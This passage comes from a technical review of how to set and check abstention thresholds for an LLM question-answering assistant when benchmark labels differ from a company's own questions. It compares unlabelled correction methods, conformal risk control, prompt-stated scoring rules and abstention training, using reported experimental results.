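The most useful comparison for the company is between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. In both datasets, the passage for an unanswerable question is closely related to the question but leaves out the answer, and each question stands alone. These similarities would have given a developer good reason to reuse the detector, but reusing its threshold as well would have withheld most of the useful answers. If 900 of the company's 1,000 questions are answerable and resemble MuSiQue's, the reused threshold would let through answers to 148 of them, and the corrected threshold 695. Lavi and colleagues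 made that correction with 800 labelled questions from the target dataset.

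## Can unlabelled target questions correct a borrowed threshold?

Lavi and colleagues needed 800 labelled questions to correct their threshold for MuSiQue. The company has its labelled benchmark and a log of 1,000 unlabelled questions with scores. Several methods use both to adjust a borrowed threshold or predict how it will perform. Unlabelled questions alone can't be used to measure how often answers are right, so each method has to assume that something is the same in both the benchmark and the company's questions. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can make the threshold worse.

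### Matching the share of questions answered

Quantile matching keeps the benchmark's coverage rather than its threshold. Suppose a threshold of 0.80 accepts 60% of benchmark answers, and 15% of those are wrong. In the company's log, only 35% of drafts score at least 0.80, but 60% score at least 0.55. The developers would therefore lower the threshold to 0.55.

This is the right correction if the company's scores are lower for a reason unrelated to accuracy, such as longer answers. It assumes that the top 60% of the company's drafts are right as often as the top 60% of benchmark answers, which roughly means both sets of questions are equally hard for the model. If the scores are lower because the company's questions are harder, a lower threshold lets through more wrong answers.

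Terven and colleagues' transfer from TriviaQA to NQ-Open would have been such a case. At $t = 0.65$, quantile matching would have raised coverage with P(True) from 21.2% to 40.2%, its coverage on TriviaQA. The selective risk was already 63.2% at the lower coverage and was 70% when the system answered about half the questions, so at 40.2% coverage it would probably have been between the two. The loss in utility would have roughly doubled.

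### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, also proposed a practical estimator called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the labelled source data.
2. Find the cutoff $c$ at which the share of source scores above $c$ equals that accuracy.
3. Compute the share of target scores above $c$, and use it as the estimate of the model's accuracy on the target.

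Suppose the model gets 700 of 1,000 benchmark questions right, and 700 of its answers score above 0.62. If 550 of the 1,000 drafts in the company's log score above 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 55%.

The 700 benchmark answers above 0.62 are not all right. The method relies on two kinds of exception cancelling out:

$$\text{share above } c = \text{accuracy} + (\text{share wrong and above } c) - (\text{share right and below } c).$$

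The developers' choice of $c$ makes the last two terms equal on the source, and ATC assumes they are also equal on the target. If 200 of the company's 550 high-scoring drafts are wrong and only 50 of the 450 others are right, ATC estimates an accuracy of 55% when the true figure is 40%. Confident mistakes on unfamiliar material would cause this kind of overestimate.

To set an abstention threshold, the company needs the error rate among the answers it shows. It could estimate this by applying the same steps to only the answers above a candidate threshold. Suppose 85% of the benchmark answers that score above 0.70 are right, and 85% of all the answers in that group score above 0.76. If only 70% of the company's drafts above 0.70 also score above 0.76, the estimated selective risk at 0.70 is 30%. Garg and colleagues tested ATC only on whole datasets, so it is unclear how well this adaptation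 works.

On whole datasets, ATC usually estimated accuracy much better than averaging the model's confidence did, even after recalibration on the source. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Animals, same kinds as in the source | 10.5 | 4.2 |
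| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes were the same as in the source, but they contained kinds of examples absent from the model's training data. The company's contracts and manuals are also new kinds of material, and an error of 11 to 18 points would be large compared with the company's 20% limit.

### Estimating the share of unanswerable questions

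If only the base rate differs, developers can estimate it from the scores. Let $r_A$ and $r_U$ be the shares of answerable and unanswerable source questions that score above some cutoff, and let $r$ be the share of all target questions above it. If a share $q$ of the target questions is answerable, then

$$r = q\,r_A + (1-q)\,r_U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{r-r_U}{r_A-r_U}.$$

In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, 84.1% of answerable questions and 15.9% of unanswerable ones scored above 0. If 77.3% of the company's questions score above 0, the share that is answerable is $q = (0.773-0.159)/(0.841-0.159) = 0.90$. Moving the threshold from 0 to −1.10, the best value for that mix, cuts the error rate from 15.9% to 7.0% and requires no target labels.

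This calculation assumes label shift, in which the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Suppose instead that half the company's questions are answerable, as on the benchmark, but every score is 1 higher. Then 73.9% of the questions score above 0, and the formula gives an answerable share of 85%. The developers would lower the threshold to −0.87 when they should have raised it to 1. The assistant would then answer 81% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50% at the original threshold.

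The same formula gives an impossible answer when applied to Lavi and colleagues' results. On MuSiQue, their detector let through 76.5% of answerable questions and 22.2% of unanswerable ones. On SQuAD 2.0, it let through 99.6% and 81.5%, or about 90.6% of an even mix. From that figure and the MuSiQue rates, the formula gives an answerable share of 126%, so a developer would at least know that the assumption was wrong.

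### Weighting the benchmark to resemble the target

Importance weighting keeps all the labelled source examples but gives more weight to those that are typical of the target. Developers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell source questions from target questions. If the classifier gives question $x$ a probability $g(x)$ of coming from the target, its weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)} \times \frac{n_S}{n_T},$$

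where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target questions used in training. The estimated selective risk at a threshold is the total weight of the wrong answers above it, divided by the total weight of all the answers above it.

In the earlier example, 80% of the benchmark questions were lookups, with 5% of answers wrong, and 20% were comparisons, with 25% wrong. The company's shares were reversed, so each benchmark lookup gets a weight of 0.25 and each comparison a weight of 4. In a sample of 1,000 benchmark questions, the 40 wrong lookups count as 10 and the 50 wrong comparisons as 200. The weighted risk is 210 out of 1,000, or 21%, which matches the company's true risk.

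Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is about 308 here, so the 1,000 labels give about the same precision as 308 labels on questions drawn from the target task.

The method needs overlap: every kind of target question must also occur in the source. If no benchmark question resembles a question about supplier contracts, no weighting can make up for that. The problem is worse with text because a classifier may recognise the company's questions from site names or form numbers. It would then give nearly all benchmark questions a weight close to zero, and the estimate would depend on a few unusual ones.

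Weighting also assumes covariate shift, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as a common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels. This assumption can fail when the datasets differ in ways that the developers didn't measure. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used a method that adjusts only for observed differences to estimate how well language models would do on altered maths problems. The estimates were too optimistic when the alterations changed surface details such as numbers, and even more so when they changed the logic of the problem.

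*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) handles changes in both the base rate and the features, but the developer has to assume that only a few features changed.

### Averaging calibrated confidence

If a score $s$ is calibrated on the target, the expected selective risk is the average of $1-s$ over the answers above the threshold, and the developers don't need to weight anything. For example, if the three answers above the threshold have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they should contain 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 mistakes on average, a risk of 20%.

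*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this type, called PAPE, for binary classifiers on tabular data. PAPE can estimate any measure computed from the confusion matrix, which counts the right and wrong predictions for each class. Selective risk is one such measure. If the system predicts "right" for every draft above the threshold, selective risk is the share of those predictions that are false. But PAPE assumes covariate shift, so it does not account for the same question becoming harder to answer correctly. The company's free-text questions are also harder to compare with a benchmark than rows in a table are.

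In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that simple averaging beat more complex estimators in many synthetic tests under covariate shift, although the best method depended heavily on the case. Simple averaging did much worse in Garg and colleagues' tests, probably because their image classifiers were badly calibrated on the new data.

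A model's agreement with itself can also help calibrate confidence without labels. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied such a method to maths problems in eight languages, calibrating on one group of languages and testing on another. The average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities did worse than those probabilities alone when moved between maths datasets, which suggests that the relationship between token probabilities and agreement had changed. However, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that under distribution shift, agreement may rise even when predictions are consistently wrong.

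### Thresholds with a guarantee

Risk-control methods, such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm and the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, keep the most permissive threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate is within the limit. Suppose the developers compare $K$ thresholds, fixed before they look at the labels, and accept at most a probability $\delta$ that the chosen one breaks the limit. If $n$ calibration answers pass a threshold and $m$ of them are wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

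$$\frac{m}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose 200 answers pass, 24 of them are wrong, and the developers compare 10 thresholds with $\delta = 0.1$. The observed error rate is 12% and the margin is 10.7 points, so the bound is 22.7% and the threshold fails the company's 20% limit. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about 18%, so the same threshold would pass.

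A guarantee that at most 5% of all questions get a wrong answer can still allow a high selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions answered. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, it stays within the 5% limit because only 4% of all questions got a wrong answer, but its selective risk is 40%.

The error rate over all questions is easier to control than selective risk because a stricter threshold can never increase it. A stricter threshold can increase selective risk, as it did in the ten-question example. Conformal risk control, a general method for limiting an average loss, normally needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold gets stricter. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) therefore guarantees control of selective risk only as the number of calibration examples approaches infinity.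 With a risk limit of 15%, its method had average error rates of 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical ones. It answered 6 to 7 percentage points more questions than a method based on Hoeffding's bound.

Conformal prediction, a related method, instead returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that, say, 90% of these sets contain the right one. Papers call this percentage "coverage", but they also use that word for the share of questions a system answers. A system that answers only when the set has a single member can still get more than 10% of its answers wrong, because the 90% is an average over all sets, including large ones that almost always contain the right answer.

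### Why borrowed labels void the guarantee

All these guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and later questions are equally likely to appear in any order. The risk-control methods use this assumption in their bound, which treats the $m$ mistakes among $n$ answers as a binomial sample with the error rate that the system will have in use. If the labels come from a benchmark, the sample instead has the system's error rate on that benchmark, so the bound applies only to the benchmark.

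More benchmark labels don't help, because the bound's margin covers only sampling error. With 100,000 benchmark answers and an observed error rate of 10%, the bound would be barely above 10%, even if the company's error rate at that threshold were 40%.

In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) isolated the effect of the calibration data in an experiment on molecules. They kept the trained model and the test molecules fixed, and calibrated on either 441 molecules that shared scaffolds (core structures) with the training data or 428 whose scaffolds, like those of the test molecules, did not occur in the training data.

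The model predicted an interval for each molecule's lipophilicity, a measure of how well it dissolves in fat. Srivastava and Kassetty also used the model to select molecules with high lipophilicity, and set a limit on the share of false selections. That share corresponds to selective risk here.

| Result on the same test molecules | Calibrated on familiar scaffolds | Calibrated on new scaffolds |
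|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true value, target 90% | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| False selections, limit 10% | 29.8% | 13.9% |
| False selections, limit 20% | 30.3% | 16.5% |
| False selections, limit 30% | 35.8% | 30.2% |

The familiar molecules were easier for the model, so calibration on them made it look too reliable. The figures for false selections are less certain than those for the intervals, because the difference between the two columns was statistically clear only at the 20% limit, and calibration on new scaffolds often led to no selections, which counted as zero errors.

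In a second task, predicting whether a molecule enters the brain, the sets contained the right label more than 90% of the time with either kind of calibration. The model's probabilities were also more accurate on new scaffolds than on a random split of the data. Unfamiliar material is therefore not always harder, and a developer can't tell from its novelty alone whether a borrowed threshold will be too high or too low.

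### Shift-aware versions on language models

Several researchers have tried to restore such guarantees by weighting the calibration examples. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train a classifier on these numbers to tell source from target. They use the classifier's output to weight the source questions and set one threshold for all the target questions. They also add an artificial example with the worst possible score and a weight equal to the largest weight of any real example. This makes the threshold more cautious when only a few source questions resemble the target.

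They tested the method on 16 open models with multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, aiming for 90% of the sets to contain the right answer. Without weights, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. Weighting raised the median share of sets containing the right answer for every model and reduced the number of serious shortfalls, but it also made the sets somewhat larger.

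The theory behind the method guarantees 90% minus a gap that depends on how much the scores of right answers differ between the two subjects. A developer can't measure that difference without target labels. The experiment measured whether sets contained the right answer, so it doesn't show that weighting would keep selective risk within a limit.

In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) studied targets that contain the same groups as the source but in unknown proportions. In their main tests, a classifier estimated which group each image came from, and they used its estimates to weight the calibration images. They created 100 mixtures of 26 groups, again with a goal of 90%.

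| Method | Average share of sets with the right label | Standard deviation across mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 90.5% | 2.6 points |
| Weights for each image | 91.0% | 0.9 points |
| Weights for each mixture | 91.2% | 0.6 points |

The unweighted average looks fine because mixtures with too many failures offset mixtures with too few. A company has only one mixture, so the spread across mixtures matters more to it than the average.

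Wang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-3-8B on mixtures of TriviaQA questions and school maths problems. They set a threshold to flag a chosen share of the model's wrong answers, giving more weight to calibration questions similar to the one being answered. Across mixtures, the share flagged stayed closer to the target than with an unweighted threshold. But the labelled data included both datasets, which for the company would be like having a benchmark that already contained questions about its own manuals.

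*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of selective risk. It used language models that choose from a list of options, such as topics or intentions. The study set thresholds for a 10% error limit using labels from six tasks, then tested those thresholds under nine kinds of shift with three training runs each, or 27 tests per model.

| Threshold rule | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over 10% | Qwen3-0.6B: average error | Qwen3-4B: tests over 10% | Qwen3-4B: average error |
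|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, with an upper bound | 15 | 16.0% | 5 | 7.7% |
| Learned score, with an upper bound | 5 | 6.4% | 3 | 4.8% |
| Conformal sets, answering only if one option is left | 14 | 24.5% | 9 | 12.1% |

The first two rules used the same bound and the same labels, so the learned score's better results came from the score itself. Besides the highest probability, it used the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. The highest probability alone may not mean the same thing with 77 options as with four.

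Saeed and colleagues also used unlabelled information. They measured how far each input was from the labelled data and applied a more cautious threshold to unfamiliar inputs, but this changed little. Applying the stricter of two thresholds to every input worked better, with three tests over the limit for the smaller model and two for the larger. However, they found this rule only after seeing the results. For some shifts, no threshold would have been good enough. On a set of banking requests and a set of financial tweets, the smaller model was wrong in 30% to 60% of even the 5% of decisions it was most confident about.

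### What unlabelled data can check

Developers can test some of these assumptions with the log alone. To check for overlap, they can train a classifier to separate benchmark questions from employees' questions. If the classifier is nearly perfect, or the effective sample size is tiny, importance weighting won't give a useful estimate.

Developers can also test the label shift assumption by estimating the share of answerable questions at different cutoffs. If the assumption holds, the estimates should be about the same. In the example where every score rose by 1, a cutoff of 0 gives a share of 85% but a cutoff of 1 gives 100%, so the scores within the classes have changed. Matching estimates would not prove the assumption, because the scores within the classes could have changed in a way that looks like a new mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

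| Method | What the log can show | What only target labels can show |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | Whether the scores have moved | Whether the questions are equally difficult |
| ATC | How many drafts score above the cutoff | Whether wrong drafts above it balance right ones below |
| Base-rate estimation | Whether some mix of the source scores fits the target scores | Whether scores within each class are unchanged |
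| Importance weighting | Whether the questions overlap | Whether similar questions are answered correctly equally often |
| Risk control | Whether questions or scores differ from the calibration data | Whether the error rate at the threshold is the same |

A statistical test for drift covers only the middle column. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option with how often it had done so before. This comparison detected 95% to 99% of changes in the options' base rates, while tests based on confidence or on the content of the inputs missed them. However, an input's distance from the labelled data barely predicted whether a particular decision was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger.

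None of these checks would reveal that the assistant was using last year's travel rules. The company would find out only when someone compared an answer with the current rules, either in a planned review or after an employee complained.

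## Can the model be told or trained when to abstain instead?

Developers could let the model decide when to abstain, rather than correct a borrowed threshold. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Students guess less if they know wrong answers lose points, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt with the question.

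With $t = 0.75$, the company's prompt would tell the model that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, and that it should abstain if its answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. The model would apply this threshold to its own confidence, so the developers would have no score to compute or cutoff to tune. If wrong answers became more harmful, the developers would only need to raise the number in the prompt.

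Moon points out that this requires the model to treat abstaining as a possible reply, compare the stated threshold with a probability of being right, and estimate that probability well enough to be useful.

### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four models using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table gives the average score per question, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. The first column of scores is for prompts that didn't mention the rule. Moon quotes the scores given here for penalties of 3 and 9.

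| Model | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule raised all four models' scores at a penalty of 1, and they abstained more as $t$ rose. But they didn't abstain enough, and at $t = 0.75$ and $0.9$ all four would have scored higher by never answering. Gemini's score of −1.50 at $t = 0.9$ is what a system would get if it answered every question and was right 75% of the time, although under the rule each answer should be at least 90% likely to be correct.

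A second step improved the scores at every penalty. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 without using any labels.

Simpler instructions can also greatly change how often a model abstains. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions when the prompt contained only the question, and on 1.5% when the prompt told it never to abstain. The share of all questions it answered correctly rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

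### A line that matters more than the threshold

Moon tested whether changing the threshold stated in the prompt changes how often models abstain. Moon gave the 12 checkpoints from the P(True) experiments 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, with different thresholds in the prompt. Some prompts also included a line that allowed only two kinds of reply, an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

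| Prompt | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At $t = 0.75$, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Making the threshold stricter, by raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

A developer who tested only the prompt with the line, at $t = 0.9$, would see a very cautious model and might conclude that it was following the rule. But the model would have been just as cautious at $t = 0.5$, where it should have answered far more questions. The next table compares the line with an external threshold on P(True), recalibrated with labels from the same mix of questions. Utility is averaged over the checkpoints.

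| $t$ | Line: answered | Line: right | Line: utility | External: answered | External: right | External: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | +0.025 | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | +0.008 | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | −0.005 | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |

With the line, the models answered roughly the same share of questions at every threshold, and a little over 80% of their answers were correct. That is too strict for $t = 0.5$ and slightly too lenient for $t = 0.9$.

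A model that abstains on almost every question at all three thresholds may still be following the rule, because it may give almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. With the line and $t = 0.5$, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions. When forced to answer those 483, it got 32% right. It may have followed the rule using poor estimates of its own accuracy, but the result would be the same for the company.

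Without the line, some decisions didn't fit the rule. A model that follows the rule and whose confidence in an answer stays fixed can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one, but the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%. The experiment couldn't rule out that the stated threshold itself changed a model's confidence.

Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate anything. The prompt gave a model its own answer and the probability that it was right, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If that probability was 70%, the model should give the answer at $t = 0.5$ and abstain at $t = 0.9$. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers with the threshold in the prompt,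 raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

Other changes of wording also had more effect than the threshold. At $t = 0.75$, without the line, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A request for a short reply led to a rate of 9%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to 55%.

These models are fairly small, and size may matter. OLMo 2 32B scored well above zero with the plain rule at $t = 0.75$. But Moon cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o had a similar problem, abstaining on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

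The line's one clear advantage over a borrowed threshold was on PopQA at $t = 0.75$, where it had a utility of +0.005 and the threshold borrowed from TriviaQA did worse than never answering. The line avoided a loss there because a model that rarely answers can't lose much. When Moon borrowed a threshold from PopQA and used it on TriviaQA at $t = 0.5$, the threshold beat the line by 0.104. In Kamiński and colleagues' test with unanswerable questions, a simple instruction to abstain beat their probe.

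### Training on stated thresholds

If a model doesn't follow a threshold in the prompt, developers can try to train it to. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each question appeared with a threshold of 0.5, with a threshold of 0.9, with no rule, and with an instruction never to abstain. When the prompt stated a threshold, the target response was the model's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. The recalibration used answers marked right or wrong, so this training needs labels too.

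Moon tested the model on 1,000 TriviaQA and PopQA questions, and later trained a second version with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The last column shows how many questions the model would answer if it followed the training rule exactly.

| Threshold in the prompt | Answered, trained on two thresholds | Answered, trained on four | Recalibrated P(True) above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
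| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3, which was not used in training, than at the stricter 0.5. One likely reason is that at 0.9, one of its two training thresholds, only 3.3% of the training questions called for an answer, so the correct response there was almost always to abstain.

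The second version behaved much more sensibly. It answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, and it scored above zero at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds absent from its training data. But at 0.75 it did no better than never answering. It also failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the training rule closely enough.

Both versions were also sensitive to the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at $t = 0.75$, both versions answered about 93% of the questions. If the company's developers added such a line to shorten replies, they could undo the training without noticing.

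The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. With 1 point for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, training raised its average score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to +0.088. This was a single training run tested on 500 questions, but it shows that the failure on OLMo 3 isn't universal. Qwen's training data were also better balanced, with 29% of questions calling for an answer at a threshold of 0.9.

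### Reinforcement learning

Developers can also reward a model according to the scoring rule so that it learns when to abstain. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions, with thresholds $t$ of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 stated in the prompts. A right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and training made a reply more likely if its reward was above the average of the other seven.

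Comparing each reply's reward with the average of the others cancels out the threshold when all the replies are answers rather than abstentions, because raising $t$ lowers every reward by the same amount. Suppose two of the eight replies are right and six are wrong. At $t = 0.6$, a right answer earns 0.4 and the other seven replies average −0.457, a difference of 0.857. At $t = 0.9$, it earns 0.1 and the others average −0.757, which is the same difference. The model therefore learns nothing about the threshold from these replies.

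If one of the six wrong replies is an abstention instead, its reward is 0.314 above the average of the other replies at $t = 0.6$ and 0.614 above it at $t = 0.9$, so the higher threshold encourages abstention more strongly. Training can only reinforce abstention when the model abstains, so this rarely happens if the model rarely abstains at the start.

Terven and colleagues compared four versions of the training, with three runs of each. The versions differed in the number of replies compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and whether the reward used the threshold in the prompt or a fixed 0.75. None of these changes had a clear effect on utility. Using the prompt's threshold in the reward raised utility in two runs and lowered it in the third, with an average gain of 0.036 (99% interval −0.022 to 0.084).

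Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points in the version rewarded with the stated threshold and by 2.2 points in the version rewarded with the fixed one, so the small response to the prompt didn't depend on rewarding the model for following the stated threshold. On NQ-Open, all four versions scored lower than a model that never answers would. These results don't rule out reinforcement learning in general, because the training was short and covered only one model.

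### Training without labels

Asaria and colleagues came closest to training without labels. They taught models to reply "I'm not sure" to questions where answer probability was low, and trained each model on its own answers to the rest, whether right or wrong. They compared this with training that used labels to replace wrong answers with "I'm not sure".

Training with labels and training without them produced no statistically detectable difference in error rates on any of six models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was wrong on 44.5% of questions before training. After training, it answered about 38% of questions, and 14.9% of those answers were wrong with labels and 16.4% without. The test used 700 questions and one training run per method, so it could have missed a modest difference.

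The label-free method still relied on labels for its cutoff, because Asaria and colleagues set the cutoff so that each model answered the same share of questions as its label-trained version. A company without a label-trained version would have to choose how often the model abstains.

The training and test questions also came from TriviaQA and PopQA in the same proportions, although no person, place or other subject appeared in both sets. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the trained model would behave on a different dataset. The company could avoid a change of dataset by training on its own unlabelled questions. But if the model were confidently wrong about hotel allowances, this training would reinforce the mistake.

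### Keeping the threshold outside the model

A model trained to abstain is also hard to adjust. In their October 2026 comparison of abstention methods, Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained each of three models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, then tested them on three datasets. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased, the opposite of the intended effect.

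Zhang and colleagues propose training the model only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to an adjustable threshold outside it. With a probe's output as the score, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons.

TruthRL did better than a threshold on the untrained model because it answered more questions correctly. It was no better at choosing when to abstain. Of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, the untrained model would have got 84.3% wrong. An external threshold based on agreement between samples had a similar figure, 84.6%.

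An external threshold lets the company change the share of questions the model answers without retraining it, but the developers still have to choose the threshold. The accuracy training also often weakened the model's own confidence signals, and the probe needed refitting on labelled answers afterwards.

### Choosing a prompt with borrowed labels

A developer who relies on a prompt still has to choose its wording. To test making that choice with labels from another dataset, Moon used TriviaQA labels to pick one of three options for each checkpoint (the plain rule, the rule with the "I abstain" line, or never answering), then applied that option to PopQA.

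At $t = 0.75$, choosing between the prompts with the labels selected the line for 11 of the 12 checkpoints, and it worked on PopQA. At $t = 0.5$, the same method selected the plain rule for 10 of the 12, and the chosen prompts averaged a utility of −0.062 on PopQA, worse than the −0.011 of a P(True) threshold set with the same labels.

The choice of prompt therefore acts as a threshold and can fail in the same way on a new task. Training instead sets the threshold through the share of examples that end in "I'm not sure", which makes it harder to change. The company could run several prompts on its log and find that the model abstains on 20% of the questions with one prompt and 91% with another. Someone would have to mark some of the answers to find out which prompt comes closer to the company's limit of one wrong answer in five.

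## How many labels from the target task are enough?

The number of labels needed depends on whether developers want to choose a threshold, check whether a borrowed one works, or certify that the error rate is below a limit. Roughly choosing a threshold can take as few as 20 labels, while certifying a strict limit can take hundreds.

### Choosing a threshold

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. The confidence score was the probability a model gave to the letter of its answer. For each model, they picked the threshold that earned the most points on a small random sample of labelled questions, then used it on the rest. The table shows points per 100 questions, with 1 point for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, which is the cost rule at $t = 2/3$.

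| Model | Never abstaining | 10 labels | 20 labels | Half of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −29.4 | −6.4 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −24.3 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 66.0 |

For these models, a threshold set with 20 labels did almost as well as one set with half the data, which was over 10,000 questions. But these results are measured against a system that never abstains, and a weak model can easily beat that by abstaining on nearly everything. With 20 labels, five of the 14 models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

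Twenty labels were also less reliable on individual datasets. When the penalty for a wrong answer was only 1 point, the chosen threshold lowered Mistral 7B's score on ARC, the school science questions, from 41.9 to 35.2. On TruthfulQA, with a penalty of 2 points, Yi 34B abstained on only 5% of questions and scored −34.3.

Under a stricter scoring rule, Moon needed more labels to do better than never answering. At $t = 0.75$, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, OLMo 3 7B averaged −0.042 points per question with 100 labels for recalibrating P(True), +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with all 2,540. The labels came from TriviaQA, while half the test questions came from PopQA, so these figures don't show how well 200 labels from the target task would work.

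Even with all 2,540 labels, the recalibrated threshold did worse at $t = 0.9$ than never answering. Only 3.3% of the labelled training questions had an answer whose estimated chance of being right exceeded 0.9. A random sample of 100 questions would contain about three of these, too few to show how often such answers are right. A developer using a stricter rule needs more labels to get a reasonable number of answers near the cutoff.

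### Certifying an error limit

Suppose the developers fix a threshold, mark a random sample of $n$ answers that pass it, and find no mistakes. If the true selective risk is $r$, the chance of such a perfect sample is $(1-r)^n$. They can rule out, at 95% confidence, any risk that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest risk they can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

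This is roughly $3/n$ for large samples.

| Accepted answers marked, all right | Upper limit on selective risk | Questions needed at 30% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 47 |
| 18 | 15% | 60 |
| 59 | 5% | 197 |
| 299 | 1% | 997 |

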